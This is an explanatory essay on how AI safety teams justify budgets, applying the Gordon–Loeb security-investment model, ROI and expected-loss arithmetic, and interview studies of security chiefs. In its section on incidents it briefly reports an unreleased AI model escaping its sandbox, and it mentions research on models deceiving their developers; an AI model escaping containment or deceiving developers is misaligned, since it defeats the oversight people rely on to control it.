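# How internal budget justification shapes investment in AI safety work inside companies

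## How companies decide what a safety team gets

An AI safety team's main job is to prevent harm from its company's AI systems. Such teams go by many names, including trust and safety, alignment, preparedness and responsible AI. "Responsible AI" is the usual corporate label for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety in AI products. The teams' work ranges from testing whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon to removing fraudulent advertisements. Very little of it brings in revenue directly, so a safety team depends on what the company's managers grant it. It has to give them an internal budget justification, which is an explanation of why people, money or machines would do more good there than in a team that builds or sells products.

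Safety teams often lose out when companies allocate resources. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies of people who do responsible AI work, and more than 120 of the studies mention that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. Most of the studies rely on interviews with the practitioners, who have some interest in reporting that they get too little, so the studies are more reliable evidence of how teams lose out than of how much they lose.

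### Headcount, compute and time

Senior executives usually set a company's total headcount, the number of staff positions it may fill, once a year in the financial plan. Division heads then divide their share among their teams. AI companies publish very little about this process, so outsiders mostly see the outcome. Deng and colleagues found reports of severely understaffed teams, and of companies that assign engineers and data scientists to core model development first. Even responsible-AI practitioners in mid-level and senior posts often steer hiring toward product and model work, which suggests that these posts create pressure to do so, and that a lack of sympathy for responsible-AI work is not the only cause.

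Compute is the processing capacity that trains, tests and runs AI models. Safety teams need it for experiments and for monitoring models in use. OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Fortune reported in May 2024 that the company reassesses its allocations every quarter. Anthropic holds daily meetings to divide compute between model development, internal use and customers, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said on the podcast Invest Like the Best (*Krishna Rao*, 2026). Each team presents what it would do with the compute and the group then discusses the return, according to Sozai's transcript of the interview, *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

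A safety team needs time before launch to test a system, and engineers need time to fix the problems it finds. Product teams and model developers often control that time. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, some practitioners could do only a surface-level check for bias when they wanted to do a deeper one, and leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

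The largest developers have more formal approval steps. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That committee can also delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, as Jay Peters of The Verge reported in September 2024. Executives therefore decide how much time safety work gets, unless the board steps in. In October 2024, Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pushed to unveil the o1 model although many staff thought it was not ready.

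Safety requirements are no longer limited to launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Under such rules, a safety team needs time at several stages and may delay other people's work at each one.

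### What a budget round does to a request

In a budget round, managers divide a limited pool among competing requests, so any chips they give the safety team are unavailable to other teams. Rao said that if Anthropic barred its own employees from using its models, the compute this freed could serve billions of dollars of revenue. Safety research also uses compute that could serve customers, and the company forgoes more revenue when customers are waiting for capacity. Safety experiments compete with other research too. Epoch AI, a research group, found that final training runs take a small share of research and development compute at the three companies it compared, and that companies at the frontier use a lot of compute on experiments to find out which ideas work at scale.

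Researchers change what they propose to improve their chances of getting resources. In The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), current and former Google employees describe a contest for chips among the cloud business, the search business and the company's AI lab. Andrew Dai, who left to found a start-up, said that people who want more compute often pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model. In 2024, a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned theirs. Google said it has a rigorous process for balancing customers' needs against long-term research. Dai was talking about research in general. A safety team with no product to improve seems to be at a disadvantage in the same contest, though it can cite regulators and scandals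 to support its requests, which most researchers cannot.

When budget reviews are more frequent, a team also has to win approval more times. Suppose a project needs three years of compute and the company reviews allocations every quarter. If the team has a 90 percent chance of winning each review, independent of the others, its chance of winning all twelve is about 28 percent (0.9^12).

Rao said Anthropic will not let its compute for model development fall below a certain level, even when that makes it harder to serve customers. How much such a minimum helps a safety team depends on what the company counts as model development.

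### The terms of the argument

Most of the arguments teams make in these budget rounds rest on a few quantities, which an invented company can illustrate. The company runs a chatbot with a 2 percent chance of a serious incident each year. An incident would cause $200 million of harm in total, of which the company would pay $50 million in compensation. Its safety team asks for $400,000 a year and expects to cut the annual chance of an incident to 1 percent.

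- Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by what it would cost. For the company, 2 percent of $50 million is $1 million a year.
- Loss avoidance means justifying spending by the expected loss it removes. Going from 2 percent to 1 percent removes $500,000 a year.
- Return on investment (ROI) is benefit minus cost, divided by cost. Here it is $500,000 minus $400,000, divided by $400,000, or 25 percent.
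- External harm is harm that falls on people outside the company and for which it does not pay. Here it is $200 million minus $50 million, or $150 million per incident.
- A protected share is a portion of resources that the company promises to safety in advance, so that the team need not win it again in each round. Five percent of 20,000 chips is 1,000 chips, whatever other teams request.

The ROI figure is only as reliable as its estimate of avoided loss. A team with a protected share of the budget doesn't have to make that estimate in later rounds, but someone still has to decide how large the share should be.

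### Why prevention earns little credit

The $500,000 in the example would never appear in the company's accounts. In *Economic Aspects of Cybersecurity*, Loeb (2014), an accounting professor, classed computer security spending with projects that save costs rather than generate revenue. He wrote that its benefits can't be measured precisely, because that would require knowing what the losses would have been without the spending.

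A product team can often measure the effect of a new feature by showing it to half of the users, withholding it from the other half and comparing sales. A safety team can run the same test on frequent harms such as spam or abusive replies, but rare events are hard to test this way. In the example, the company has an 82 percent chance of getting through ten years without an incident if it refuses the request, and a 90 percent chance if it pays. Because ten years without an incident is likely either way, managers who see that result learn almost nothing about whether the money worked.

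People in manufacturing have long made the same complaint. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) asked why most organisations get so little from well-known methods of improving quality and product development. They attributed the failure mostly to how a new effort interacts with the physical, economic, social and psychological structures around it, and only a little to the specific technique. If that carries over to AI companies, a better method of estimating avoided losses may not get a safety team much on its own, because the people who judge the estimate still work under the old incentives.

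Incidents temporarily strengthen a safety team's case for resources by giving managers a failure they can see. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was running. The escape was probably not the only reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also cites preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, so a forecast of harm seems to have influenced the decision too.

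### Four difficulties under one name

People who call a risk "hard to quantify" may mean any of four things. Loeb calculates the expected benefit of security spending by subtracting the probability of a loss after the spending from the probability before it, then multiplying by the size of the loss. (The Gordon–Loeb formula for optimal spending builds on this.) Each of those three quantities can be unknown.

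The company may not know the probability. If the true annual figure in the example is anywhere between 0.5 and 5 percent, halving it saves between $125,000 and $1.25 million, so the $400,000 request could cost far more than it saves or far less. Progress on such estimates varies between companies and, within a company, between risks. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It was still in the early stages of working out an approach for harmful manipulation, such as the use of models in influence operations.

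The cost of an incident can be just as hard to estimate. Loeb and colleagues found that a large percentage of publicly announced security breaches had no significant effect on a firm's stock market return, but the breaches that did could threaten the firm's survival. An average over such cases gives a finance department little help in estimating the cost of the next breach. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That threshold determines which risks need attention, but not what an incident would cost OpenAI.

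A company may also be unable to predict how much its spending will reduce a harm. It may know exactly what fraud costs it each year but have no idea whether ten more investigators would cut that figure by a tenth or by half. For research on whether models deceive their developers, this may be the biggest unknown, since a project can take two years of work and produce nothing usable.

Even if everyone agreed on every number in the example, a company that looked only at its own costs would count the $50 million it pays and leave out the $150 million it does not. Better data would reduce uncertainty about probability, cost and effect, but it would not give the company a financial reason to count harm to outsiders. It could even weaken the safety team's case by showing the finance department how little of the damage the company would bear. The calculation changes when the company faces a liability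 rule or a regulation, when customers leave, or when executives care about outsiders' losses for their own sake. Loeb lists effects on other firms among the features of security investment, but his formula includes only the firm's own loss.

### Underfunded by whose standard

A claim that a safety team is underfunded needs a benchmark, and two are common. The first is the company's own interest, by which a team is underfunded if the company rejects spending that would save the company more than it costs. The second is society's interest, which uses the same test but counts the savings to everyone.

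At $400,000, the request in the example passes both tests, and a company that refuses it is making a mistake even from the shareholders' point of view. If the same work cost $800,000, refusing would make financial sense for the company, because the work would save it only $500,000. But the work would save society as a whole 1 percent of $200 million, or $2 million, so by that benchmark the refusal leaves the team underfunded, and better forecasting by the company would not change that.

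Managers who cannot tell a 0.5 percent risk from a 5 percent one may ignore it, but they may also overspend on it, especially in the months after a scandal. Which error is more common is an empirical question, so uncertainty alone does not show that a safety team gets too little.

### Five questions for every case

Companies rarely publish a safety team's request together with the decision on it. Accounts of these decisions are fragmentary and often come from people who left unhappy. They are easier to compare if one asks the same five questions of each: what did the team request, how did it justify the request, who decided, what did they grant, and what happened afterward?

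A dispute over research outside safety shows how a company can decide such requests. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, requested more compute and staff to develop models that keep learning from new data without losing what they already know. As far as the public record shows, he argued that this research deserved a place. OpenAI's leadership granted him nothing, with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as the main opponent, and Tworek left in January 2026. The Irish Times' article attributes this account to people close to the dispute. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the wider charge that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research and said that such work took up most of its compute and investment.

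Pachocki reportedly thought Tworek's approach less promising than the company's existing one, so the refusal does not simply show that the company favored a product over research. Refusals and approvals of safety requests need the same careful interpretation, since a company may also approve a request for reasons the team never gave. Of the five, what happened after the decision is the hardest to interpret. An incident after a refusal counts against the decision only if the spending would have prevented it, which again requires estimating what would have happened if the company had decided differently.

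## The Gordon–Loeb model of how much to spend on preventing a loss

A positive return on investment shows that granting a request is better than spending nothing, but not that the request is the right size. The best-known model for determining the right size comes from computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should pay to protect a set of information, such as a customer list, from a breach. Several researchers have since applied the model to AI.

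### How the model works

The model has four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds nothing to its present defenses.
- L, the potential loss, is what a breach would cost the company, multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. The examples below treat an attempt as certain, so v is simply the probability of an incident.
- z is the extra money the company spends on security.
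- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the company has spent z.

Before any new spending, the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers it to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is the reduction minus the cost:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar lowers the breach probability, but by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum brings the probability to zero. The net benefit is then greatest where its derivative with respect to z is zero:

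−(∂S/∂z)L = 1

The left side is the expected loss that one more dollar removes, and the right side is the dollar spent. A company should keep spending until the last dollar removes one dollar of expected loss. If the first dollar removes less than that, the company should spend nothing.

To go further, Gordon and Loeb tried two families of formulas for S. In Class I, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. In Class II, S = v^(αz + 1). They proved that in both families the optimal spending is always less than vL/e, where e is about 2.718, or about 37 percent of the expected loss. For Class I, the optimal spending is at most (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1) of the expected loss, which is 25 percent when β is 1 and about 30 percent when β is 2. This maximum approaches 37 percent only as β grows without limit.

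The 37 percent figure is therefore a ceiling. A company that always spent 37 percent of its expected loss would overspend in every case the proof covers.

The chatbot company's safety team asked for $400,000, which was 40 percent of the company's expected loss of $1 million a year. The request was above the model's ceiling even though its return was 25 percent. If the spending follows Class I with β = 1, and $400,000 halves the risk as the team expects, the best amount is about $232,000. The remaining $168,000 would remove only about $132,000 of expected loss. The full request is still better than spending nothing because the net gain from the first $232,000 is larger than the net loss from the rest.

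### A worked example

Suppose another invented company would lose $50 million in a serious incident, and that S = v/(αz + 1), with α equal to 1 per $1 million. Spending $1 million then halves the probability of an incident, and spending $4 million cuts it to a fifth of its original level. In millions of dollars, the net benefit is vL − vL/(z + 1) − z. Setting the derivative to zero gives vL/(z + 1)² = 1, so the optimum is z = √(vL) − 1.

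If the probability is 20 percent, the expected loss is $10 million and the optimal spending is √10 − 1, or about $2.16 million. That spending cuts the probability to 6.3 percent and leaves an expected loss of $3.16 million. If the company raised its spending to the 37 percent ceiling, it would spend another $1.52 million to remove $1.02 million of expected loss.

| Probability of an incident (v) | Expected loss | Optimal spending | 37 percent ceiling |
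|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $1 million | $0 | $0.37 million |
| 0.08 | $4 million | $1 million | $1.47 million |
| 0.2 | $10 million | $2.16 million | $3.68 million |
| 0.5 | $25 million | $4 million | $9.20 million |

A 2 percent chance of losing $50 million justifies no spending at all here, because the model's assumed productivity means that halving the risk costs $1 million, as much as the whole expected loss.

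The example also shows that a finance department that ranks requests by ROI can prefer a small request over a larger one that would gain the company far more in total. At 20 percent, spending the optimal $2.16 million earns a return of about 216 percent, while spending only $100,000 would earn about 809 percent.

### When the team cannot estimate the probability

A team that asks this company for $2.16 million has to defend the 20 percent probability. If the true probability is 2 percent, the team should get nothing, and if it is 50 percent, the team should get $4 million. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to find these probabilities.

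Uncertainty does not by itself reduce the budget. In this version of the model, the benefit is proportional to v, so a company that cares only about expected values can use the average of its estimates. If 2 percent and 50 percent are equally likely, the average is 26 percent and the optimum is $2.61 million. A manager who refuses all funding because nobody knows the probability is in effect assuming an average of 2 percent or less. But the manager has reason to be wary, because the team supplies the estimates and benefits from high ones.

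The productivity of the spending matters as much and may be harder to estimate. At a fixed probability of 20 percent, the optimal spending is zero if halving the risk costs $10 million, $2.5 million if it costs $2.5 million, and $900,000 if it costs $100,000. The optimum is largest for moderately effective work, because very effective work needs little money and very ineffective work isn't worth funding.

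Vulnerability can have a similar effect. In one Class II example with a potential loss of $400,000, Gordon and Loeb find that a company should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. They illustrate high vulnerability with a company that wants to keep the planned sale of a business unit secret, but so many people could leak it that monitoring them all would cost too much. An AI company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, may face a similar problem, since outsiders can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A company can therefore consider a risk one of its most serious and still spend nothing on it, because spending would barely reduce the risk.

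Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, turned the model into a four-step guide. A company estimates the value of each set of information, estimates its vulnerability, arranges the sets in a grid by expected loss, and then adds money in increments as long as each increment pays for itself. In their hypothetical example, an appliance maker has information sets worth between $20 million and $100 million, with vulnerabilities between 20 and 80 percent, and allocates $1 million at a time. A $100 million set with a 60 percent vulnerability gets $4 million. A set of the same value with an 80 percent vulnerability gets less, because Gordon, Loeb and Zhou assume that spending reduces its vulnerability faster and the gains run out sooner.

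A safety team could ask the question in the last step, whether spending the next million would reduce expected loss by more than a million, without choosing a formula for S. But the guide's answers depend on productivity figures that its authors assumed, and they acknowledge that there is no absolute procedure for finding real ones.

### Harm to outsiders and limited liability

The original model leaves out external harm. Suppose the incident in the worked example has a 20 percent probability and would do $250 million of harm, $50 million of it to the company. The optimum for society is √50 − 1, or about $6.07 million, but the company would spend only $2.16 million. Spending the additional $3.91 million would prevent about $8.7 million of expected harm. At a probability of 2 percent, the optimum for society would be $1.24 million, and the company would spend nothing.

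Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou extended the model to such cases in 2015. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou explain that the extension replaces L with the sum of the company's private costs and the costs that fall on other organizations and individuals. In the example, this total is five times the private loss, so the ceiling rises from $3.68 million to $18.4 million. The optimal budget rises to only about 2.8 times its earlier level, because spending has diminishing returns.

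A regulator can use the extension to work out how much a company underspends, but the company still needs a financial reason to spend more, such as a fine. A fine raises spending only to the extent that the company expects to pay it, so estimates of fines, such as Meta's for scam advertising, can matter more in a budget discussion than estimates of harm.

Limited liability restricts what a legal rule can achieve. Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they invested, and the company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose the law makes the company pay for all $250 million of harm but the company is worth only $80 million. The company then counts a loss of $80 million and spends √16 − 1, or $3 million, about half of what would be best for society. Harm beyond $80 million does not change the budget, so a $25 billion disaster justifies the same $3 million. The largest technology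 companies have a far higher cap than a start-up, but a catastrophe could exceed even theirs.

Gordon and Loeb deliberately left out catastrophic losses. They reasoned that a company facing ruin would no longer be indifferent to risk, and so would spend more than their model recommends. Limited liability has the opposite effect, because owners who can lose only $80 million have no financial reason to care about losses beyond that. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who decides. A founder whose fortune and reputation are tied to one company may be more cautious than a shareholder with small stakes in many companies.

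### Where the ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 percent ceiling holds for every function that meets their assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. Willemson used functions of the form S = v(1 − z/b)^k, in which the risk falls to zero once the company has spent b, and explained how to adjust them to fit the original assumptions. With these functions, optimal spending can come close to 50 percent of the expected loss. Willemson also showed that the optimum can come arbitrarily close to 100 percent if the second derivative of S doesn't have to be continuous, a condition the economic reasoning does not seem to need.

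For example, suppose a $9 million project would eliminate an expected loss of $10 million, and each dollar spent removes an equal share of that loss. Every dollar then saves about $1.11, so the company should spend the whole $9 million, or 90 percent of the expected loss.

Baryshnikov and Lelarge later proved independently that the ceiling holds whenever S is "log-convex", according to *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023). Log-convex means that each additional dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage as the previous dollar, or a smaller one. Willemson's functions don't meet this condition because the percentage increases as the company approaches a complete fix.

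Fixed costs can also push the best level of spending above the ceiling, as Gordon and Loeb point out. Suppose the company in the worked example, with its 20 percent risk, must pay $3 million for a testing facility before any other spending has an effect. It should still invest, and its total spending of $5.16 million would be 52 percent of the expected loss. If the facility cost $5 million, the company should spend nothing. Much AI safety work seems to have similar fixed costs, since researchers may need a minimum amount of compute before they can learn anything from an experiment. Granting half of a budget request for such work can therefore be worse than granting all of it or refusing it entirely.

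This weakens attempts to use the ceiling as a general budget rule for AI. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply it to spending on controls for AI agents and call anything above it over-insuring. That conclusion follows only if the controls have no large fixed costs and their returns diminish in the way the proof requires. Willemson's more basic complaint is that there is no reason to think any function in Gordon and Loeb's two families describes a real security problem.

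### Attackers who respond and rules with steps

Gordon and Loeb treat the chance of an attack as fixed. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the company chooses its defenses first, and an attacker then decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs the attacker c, and a success is worth G. The attacker gives up once the chance of success per attempt falls below 1 − e^(−c/G). In one of their examples, an attempt costs $3,500 and a success is worth $70,000, so the threshold is about 4.9 percent.

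The company's best choice is then what Ebel and Mitra call "all in", "some" or "none". Going all in means spending enough to make the attacker give up. The best choice can switch abruptly as the initial vulnerability changes. The optimal budget can approach the entire potential loss L, because a persistent attacker would otherwise be almost certain to get through.

Misuse of AI models fits this account better than the original one, because people who want a chatbot's help with fraud can keep rewording their requests. Each attempt is also very cheap. If an attempt costs ten cents and a success is worth $1,000, the attacker gives up only when the chance of success falls to about 0.01 percent. Banning accounts or checking identities would make attempts more expensive and attackers easier to deter. Deterrence doesn't apply to ordinary errors, such as bad medical advice to an honest user, because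 they involve no attacker.

Official requirements create another problem for the model, because they often come in steps. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, study a Japanese government plan to rate companies' security from three stars to five. They assume that even three stars require more spending than a company would choose on its own, so a company that joins spends exactly what its rating requires. In their simulation, a company without a rating would spend about 39,000, while the ratings cost 60,000, 75,000 and 105,000. Companies seek three stars once 11 percent of the market has adopted the system, and four stars at 66 percent.

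When Kanai and Matsuura lowered the cost of three stars to 50,000 in their simulation, companies joined earlier but never moved up to four. They call this the "checkbox compliance trap" and expect mandatory rules to create the same risk at the required minimum. They chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the simulation shows that the trap can occur but gives little evidence of how common it is. A required minimum can make a safety team's budget request much easier to win up to that level and harder to win beyond it.

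### Updating the inputs

Gordon and Loeb accept that their model's inputs are hard to estimate. *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (University of Maryland Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) summarizes a paper in which Gordon, Loeb and Zhou list eight obstacles to setting a security budget, including extreme uncertainty about the probability of a breach and the difficulty of estimating catastrophic losses. They reply that managers can keep updating the probability, the potential loss and the effectiveness of spending as they learn more. They offer the model as a framework for a decision, and the University of Maryland Robert H. Smith School of Business (2024) said that there is "no silver bullet" for finding the amount to spend.

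The reply is convincing for frequent harms such as spam, but much less so for rare ones. Suppose an incident would cost $5 billion, its annual probability is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1 percent, and spending works as in the worked example. The optimal spending is $1.24 million at the lower probability and $6.07 million at the higher one. Five years without an incident would lower the chance that the higher probability is correct only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. Near misses and deliberate tests could change the estimate faster, but a safety team needs a budget to run the tests.

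### From data breaches to AI harms

The Gordon–Loeb model fits AI safety most closely when the losses come from everyday errors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers businesses, such as travel agencies, whose AI chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice. The spending is on additional safety training data. Tsoy's formula for the cost of errors is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's, but it is based on neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decline as its training data grows. This gives the formula some of the justification that Willemson found missing in computer security. Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

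Tsoy also finds that the shortfall may depend on a company's place in the supply chain. Competition generally leads the businesses that use a model to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit. The developer that supplies the model may invest too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of making the model safer. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that safety teams at model developers could be underfunded even if the developers' customers care a lot about errors.

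Spending needs may also rise as models improve. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company that must defend the AI systems it deploys. The optimal defense again has a square-root form and is zero below a threshold. It depends on the AI's capability multiplied by a measure of the loss from a breach. If that product goes from 4 to 9, the optimal defense for each unit of AI deployed doubles. A company that upgrades to a more capable model faces this cost before it sees any gain in productivity.

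Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can reduce its vulnerability but not the threat. An AI developer can also reduce the threat. Matsuura's extension of the model, on which Kanai and Matsuura build, lets spending reduce both. A developer can go further by delaying a release or restricting who may use its AI model. The main cost is lost revenue, which never appears in the safety team's budget, so an economic model of that budget alone can miss the most effective form of prevention.

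The model fits correlated harms less well. Gordon and Loeb did not model one investment protecting several sets of information whose risks move together. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (2022) describes correlation within a firm and across the world as a well-known feature of cyber risk, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that arrive in clusters. Harms from AI products may be even more correlated, because a flaw in one AI model reaches every customer who uses it.

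Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of suffering $1 million of harm for which the developer must pay. The expected loss is $10 million whether the customers' risks are independent or perfectly correlated, so the worked example's formula gives optimal spending of $2.16 million in both cases. But with perfect correlation, the developer faces a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion. If the developer is worth only $400 million, limited liability caps its loss at that amount. It then counts an expected loss of only $4 million, and its optimal spending falls to $1 million.

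The model fits irreversible harm worst. Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period in which all decisions and outcomes happen at once, so it leaves out what a company could learn from a first incident. Kanai and Matsuura note that other researchers, including Gordon, have studied when to spend on security, using methods that value the option to wait. Waiting can make sense for a company that expects to survive a breach and learn where its defenses were weak. But if the first serious incident does permanent harm, money the company held back until then can no longer prevent it.

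## How security teams win budgets in practice, and Microsoft's change of course

Computer security managers have had models like Gordon and Loeb's for more than twenty years, but most seem to win their budgets without them. Like AI safety teams, they ask for money to prevent losses that may never happen. For two decades, researchers have been asking them how they get it.

### What security managers tell their executives

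For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015), Moore, Dynes and Chang interviewed 40 executives for up to an hour each. Most were chief information security officers (CISOs), and 31 worked for American organizations. Eleven came from government, eight each from finance and retail, and five from health care.

Only a few of them used a numerical return on investment to set priorities. A minority, mostly in finance, said their companies still wanted requests in that form. One health care CISO called security ROI a fallacy, saying security is simply a cost of doing business. Another did not want to tell the board things like "there's a 20% chance of a $20 million breach" within five years, and doubted such claims would persuade executives.

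The CISOs who did calculate a return had unusually solid numbers. One retail CISO, whose company held tens of thousands of credit card records, knew that exposing them could bring a $2 million fine. The same CISO saw no point in calculating ROI for encryption. A CISO at a financial firm ran a nine-month program to check software for flaws and concluded that catching them early saved $1 million to $2 million.

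Su (2006), in *An Overview of Economic Approaches to Information Security Management*, wrote that much of the industry had begun to express security spending in terms of financial return. But Gordon and Loeb reported in the same year that some practitioners compared costs and benefits without relying much on formal estimates of the benefits. Journal of Accountancy's *Gauging Security ROI* (2007) reports a survey of more than 1,100 technology professionals on how their companies measured the value of security investments. The most common answer, at 43 percent, was fewer working hours spent on security problems. Only 33 percent cited a decline in breaches.

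Most of the CISOs Moore and colleagues interviewed relied on a framework, a structured list of risks or protective measures. Some used a published one, such as the framework from the US standards agency NIST, and others built their own. A CISO at a health care company, for example, started with the risks that an outside audit rated high or medium, based on their likelihood over the next 18 months and their potential impact. The CISO then picked the top 20, compared them with what the company was willing to spend, and drew up a three-year plan. Executives could see where the company stood, where it would stand after the spending, and what the difference would cost, without anyone having to put a dollar value on an avoided breach.

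Frameworks help persuade executives to fund security. One CISO took a framework-based plan to the chief executive and got three years of funding. It is less clear that frameworks direct money to the right risks. Another CISO's team routinely skipped the ten highest risks in its framework and worked on the eleventh, which the team considered the most important. Moore and colleagues found that companies paid much more attention to whether protective measures were in place than to whether those measures reduced losses.

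Several CISOs called compliance the most reliable way to get a project funded, but this argument seems to have a drawback. Of the four executives who said senior management did not support them, three said compliance was their main way to win more money. Managers who fund security because a rule requires it may see no reason to go beyond the rule, as in Kanai and Matsuura's simulation of the Japanese rating system.

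Hardly any of the CISOs admitted to copying other companies. "What peers are doing" ranked last among ways to prioritize threats, but "industry best practices" ranked first, and the two must be similar. While 46 percent of the CISOs said their own organization spent about the right amount, only 7 percent said so of their peers, and 64 percent thought their peers spent too little.

### Other companies' breaches

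By 2015 security teams could get money easily, at least outside government. In the interviews, 88 percent of participants said their budgets had grown, and none reported a cut. Executives who pushed back often did so because they doubted that the security team could hire enough people to carry out its plans. Most CISOs attributed their executives' support to breaches in the news, especially the one at the health insurer Anthem. One CISO whose budget had nearly doubled said that no request had ever been turned down, and credited "the hype." The companies that withheld support had not had a recent security problem of their own.

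*Inexpert Supervision*, a study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, suggests why news coverage matters so much. Most of the experts interviewed for it said that directors without security expertise ask either superficial questions or reactive ones, such as whether an incident in the media could happen to their company. Some boards also rely on the CISO to teach them about the risks and even about how to oversee the CISO, so the person requesting the money may have trained the directors who judge the request.

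These results need some caution because IBM, which sells security services, sponsored Moore and colleagues' study and found most of the participants. The interviews ran from February to October 2015, according to My TechDecisions, when the Anthem breach was recent. Budgets are probably tighter in many places than the interviews suggest. *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States. It found growing recognition of security as a competitive advantage, but companies still reported limited resources, a shortage of talent and cultural resistance.

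### Annualized loss expectancy and return on security investment

The calculation that most CISOs avoid is short. Annualized loss expectancy (ALE) is the expected loss for one year:

ALE = cost of one incident × expected number of incidents per year

A company that expects four payment frauds a year at $50,000 each has an ALE of $200,000. Return on security investment (ROSI) is ordinary ROI with the reduction in ALE as the benefit:

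ROSI = (ALE before − ALE after − cost) / cost

If $60,000 of staff training would halve frauds and so prevent $100,000 in losses, the return on security investment (ROSI) is about 67 percent. One CISO in the 2015 interviews wanted companies to appoint a separate risk officer who would state every risk as an expected annual loss, because everybody can understand that measure.

Because average losses can hide bad years, Carfora and Orlando (2024), in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, calculate ROSI alongside a stricter version. They take the spending level from the Gordon–Loeb model, with its 37 percent ceiling. The stricter version replaces the average loss after the spending with a worst-case loss, such as one the company would exceed in only one year out of twenty. If the company with the payment frauds could still lose $500,000 in such a year, even with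 the training, the result would be ($200,000 − $500,000 − $60,000) / $60,000, or −600 percent. The training may still be a good purchase, because the worst case could be even worse without it. But the finance department can see from this figure that the company remains exposed to large losses despite a good average return.

Both versions need a distribution of losses. Carfora and Orlando used a public database that covers only breaches that became known. It shows how many records leaked but not what the leak cost, so they had to estimate the cost from the number of records.

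### How reliable the loss figures are

The best-known cost estimates come from Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, who used a private dataset of 12,000 incidents. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) puts the typical cost of a breach at about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent annually on information security. Most incidents cost less than 0.4 percent of the company's annual revenue. Romanosky concluded that businesses lack a strong incentive to spend more, and that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing."

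That may be correct judged by the company's own interest. But Romanosky counted only what breaches cost the companies, such as investigations, notifications and lawsuits. He didn't count harm to customers, such as weeks spent dealing with identity theft, unless the company paid for it, so the finding can't show that spending is adequate for society.

The typical figure also leaves out the extremes. CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the US cybersecurity agency, lists 921 incidents with costs from Romanosky's work. The median cost was $250,000, the mean $7.84 million and the maximum $750 million. The most expensive incident accounts for about a tenth of the total cost.

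Suppose a company has a 5 percent annual chance of an incident, and a $50,000 measure would halve it. The ROSI depends almost entirely on which published figure the security team uses for the cost of an incident:

| Cost of one incident | ALE before | Annual saving | ROSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 (Romanosky's median) | $12,500 | $6,250 | −88 percent |
| $3 million (a 2025 median, from Cyentia) | $150,000 | $75,000 | 50 percent |
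| $7.03 million (Romanosky's mean without the largest incident) | $352,000 | $176,000 | 252 percent |
| $7.84 million (Romanosky's mean) | $392,000 | $196,000 | 292 percent |

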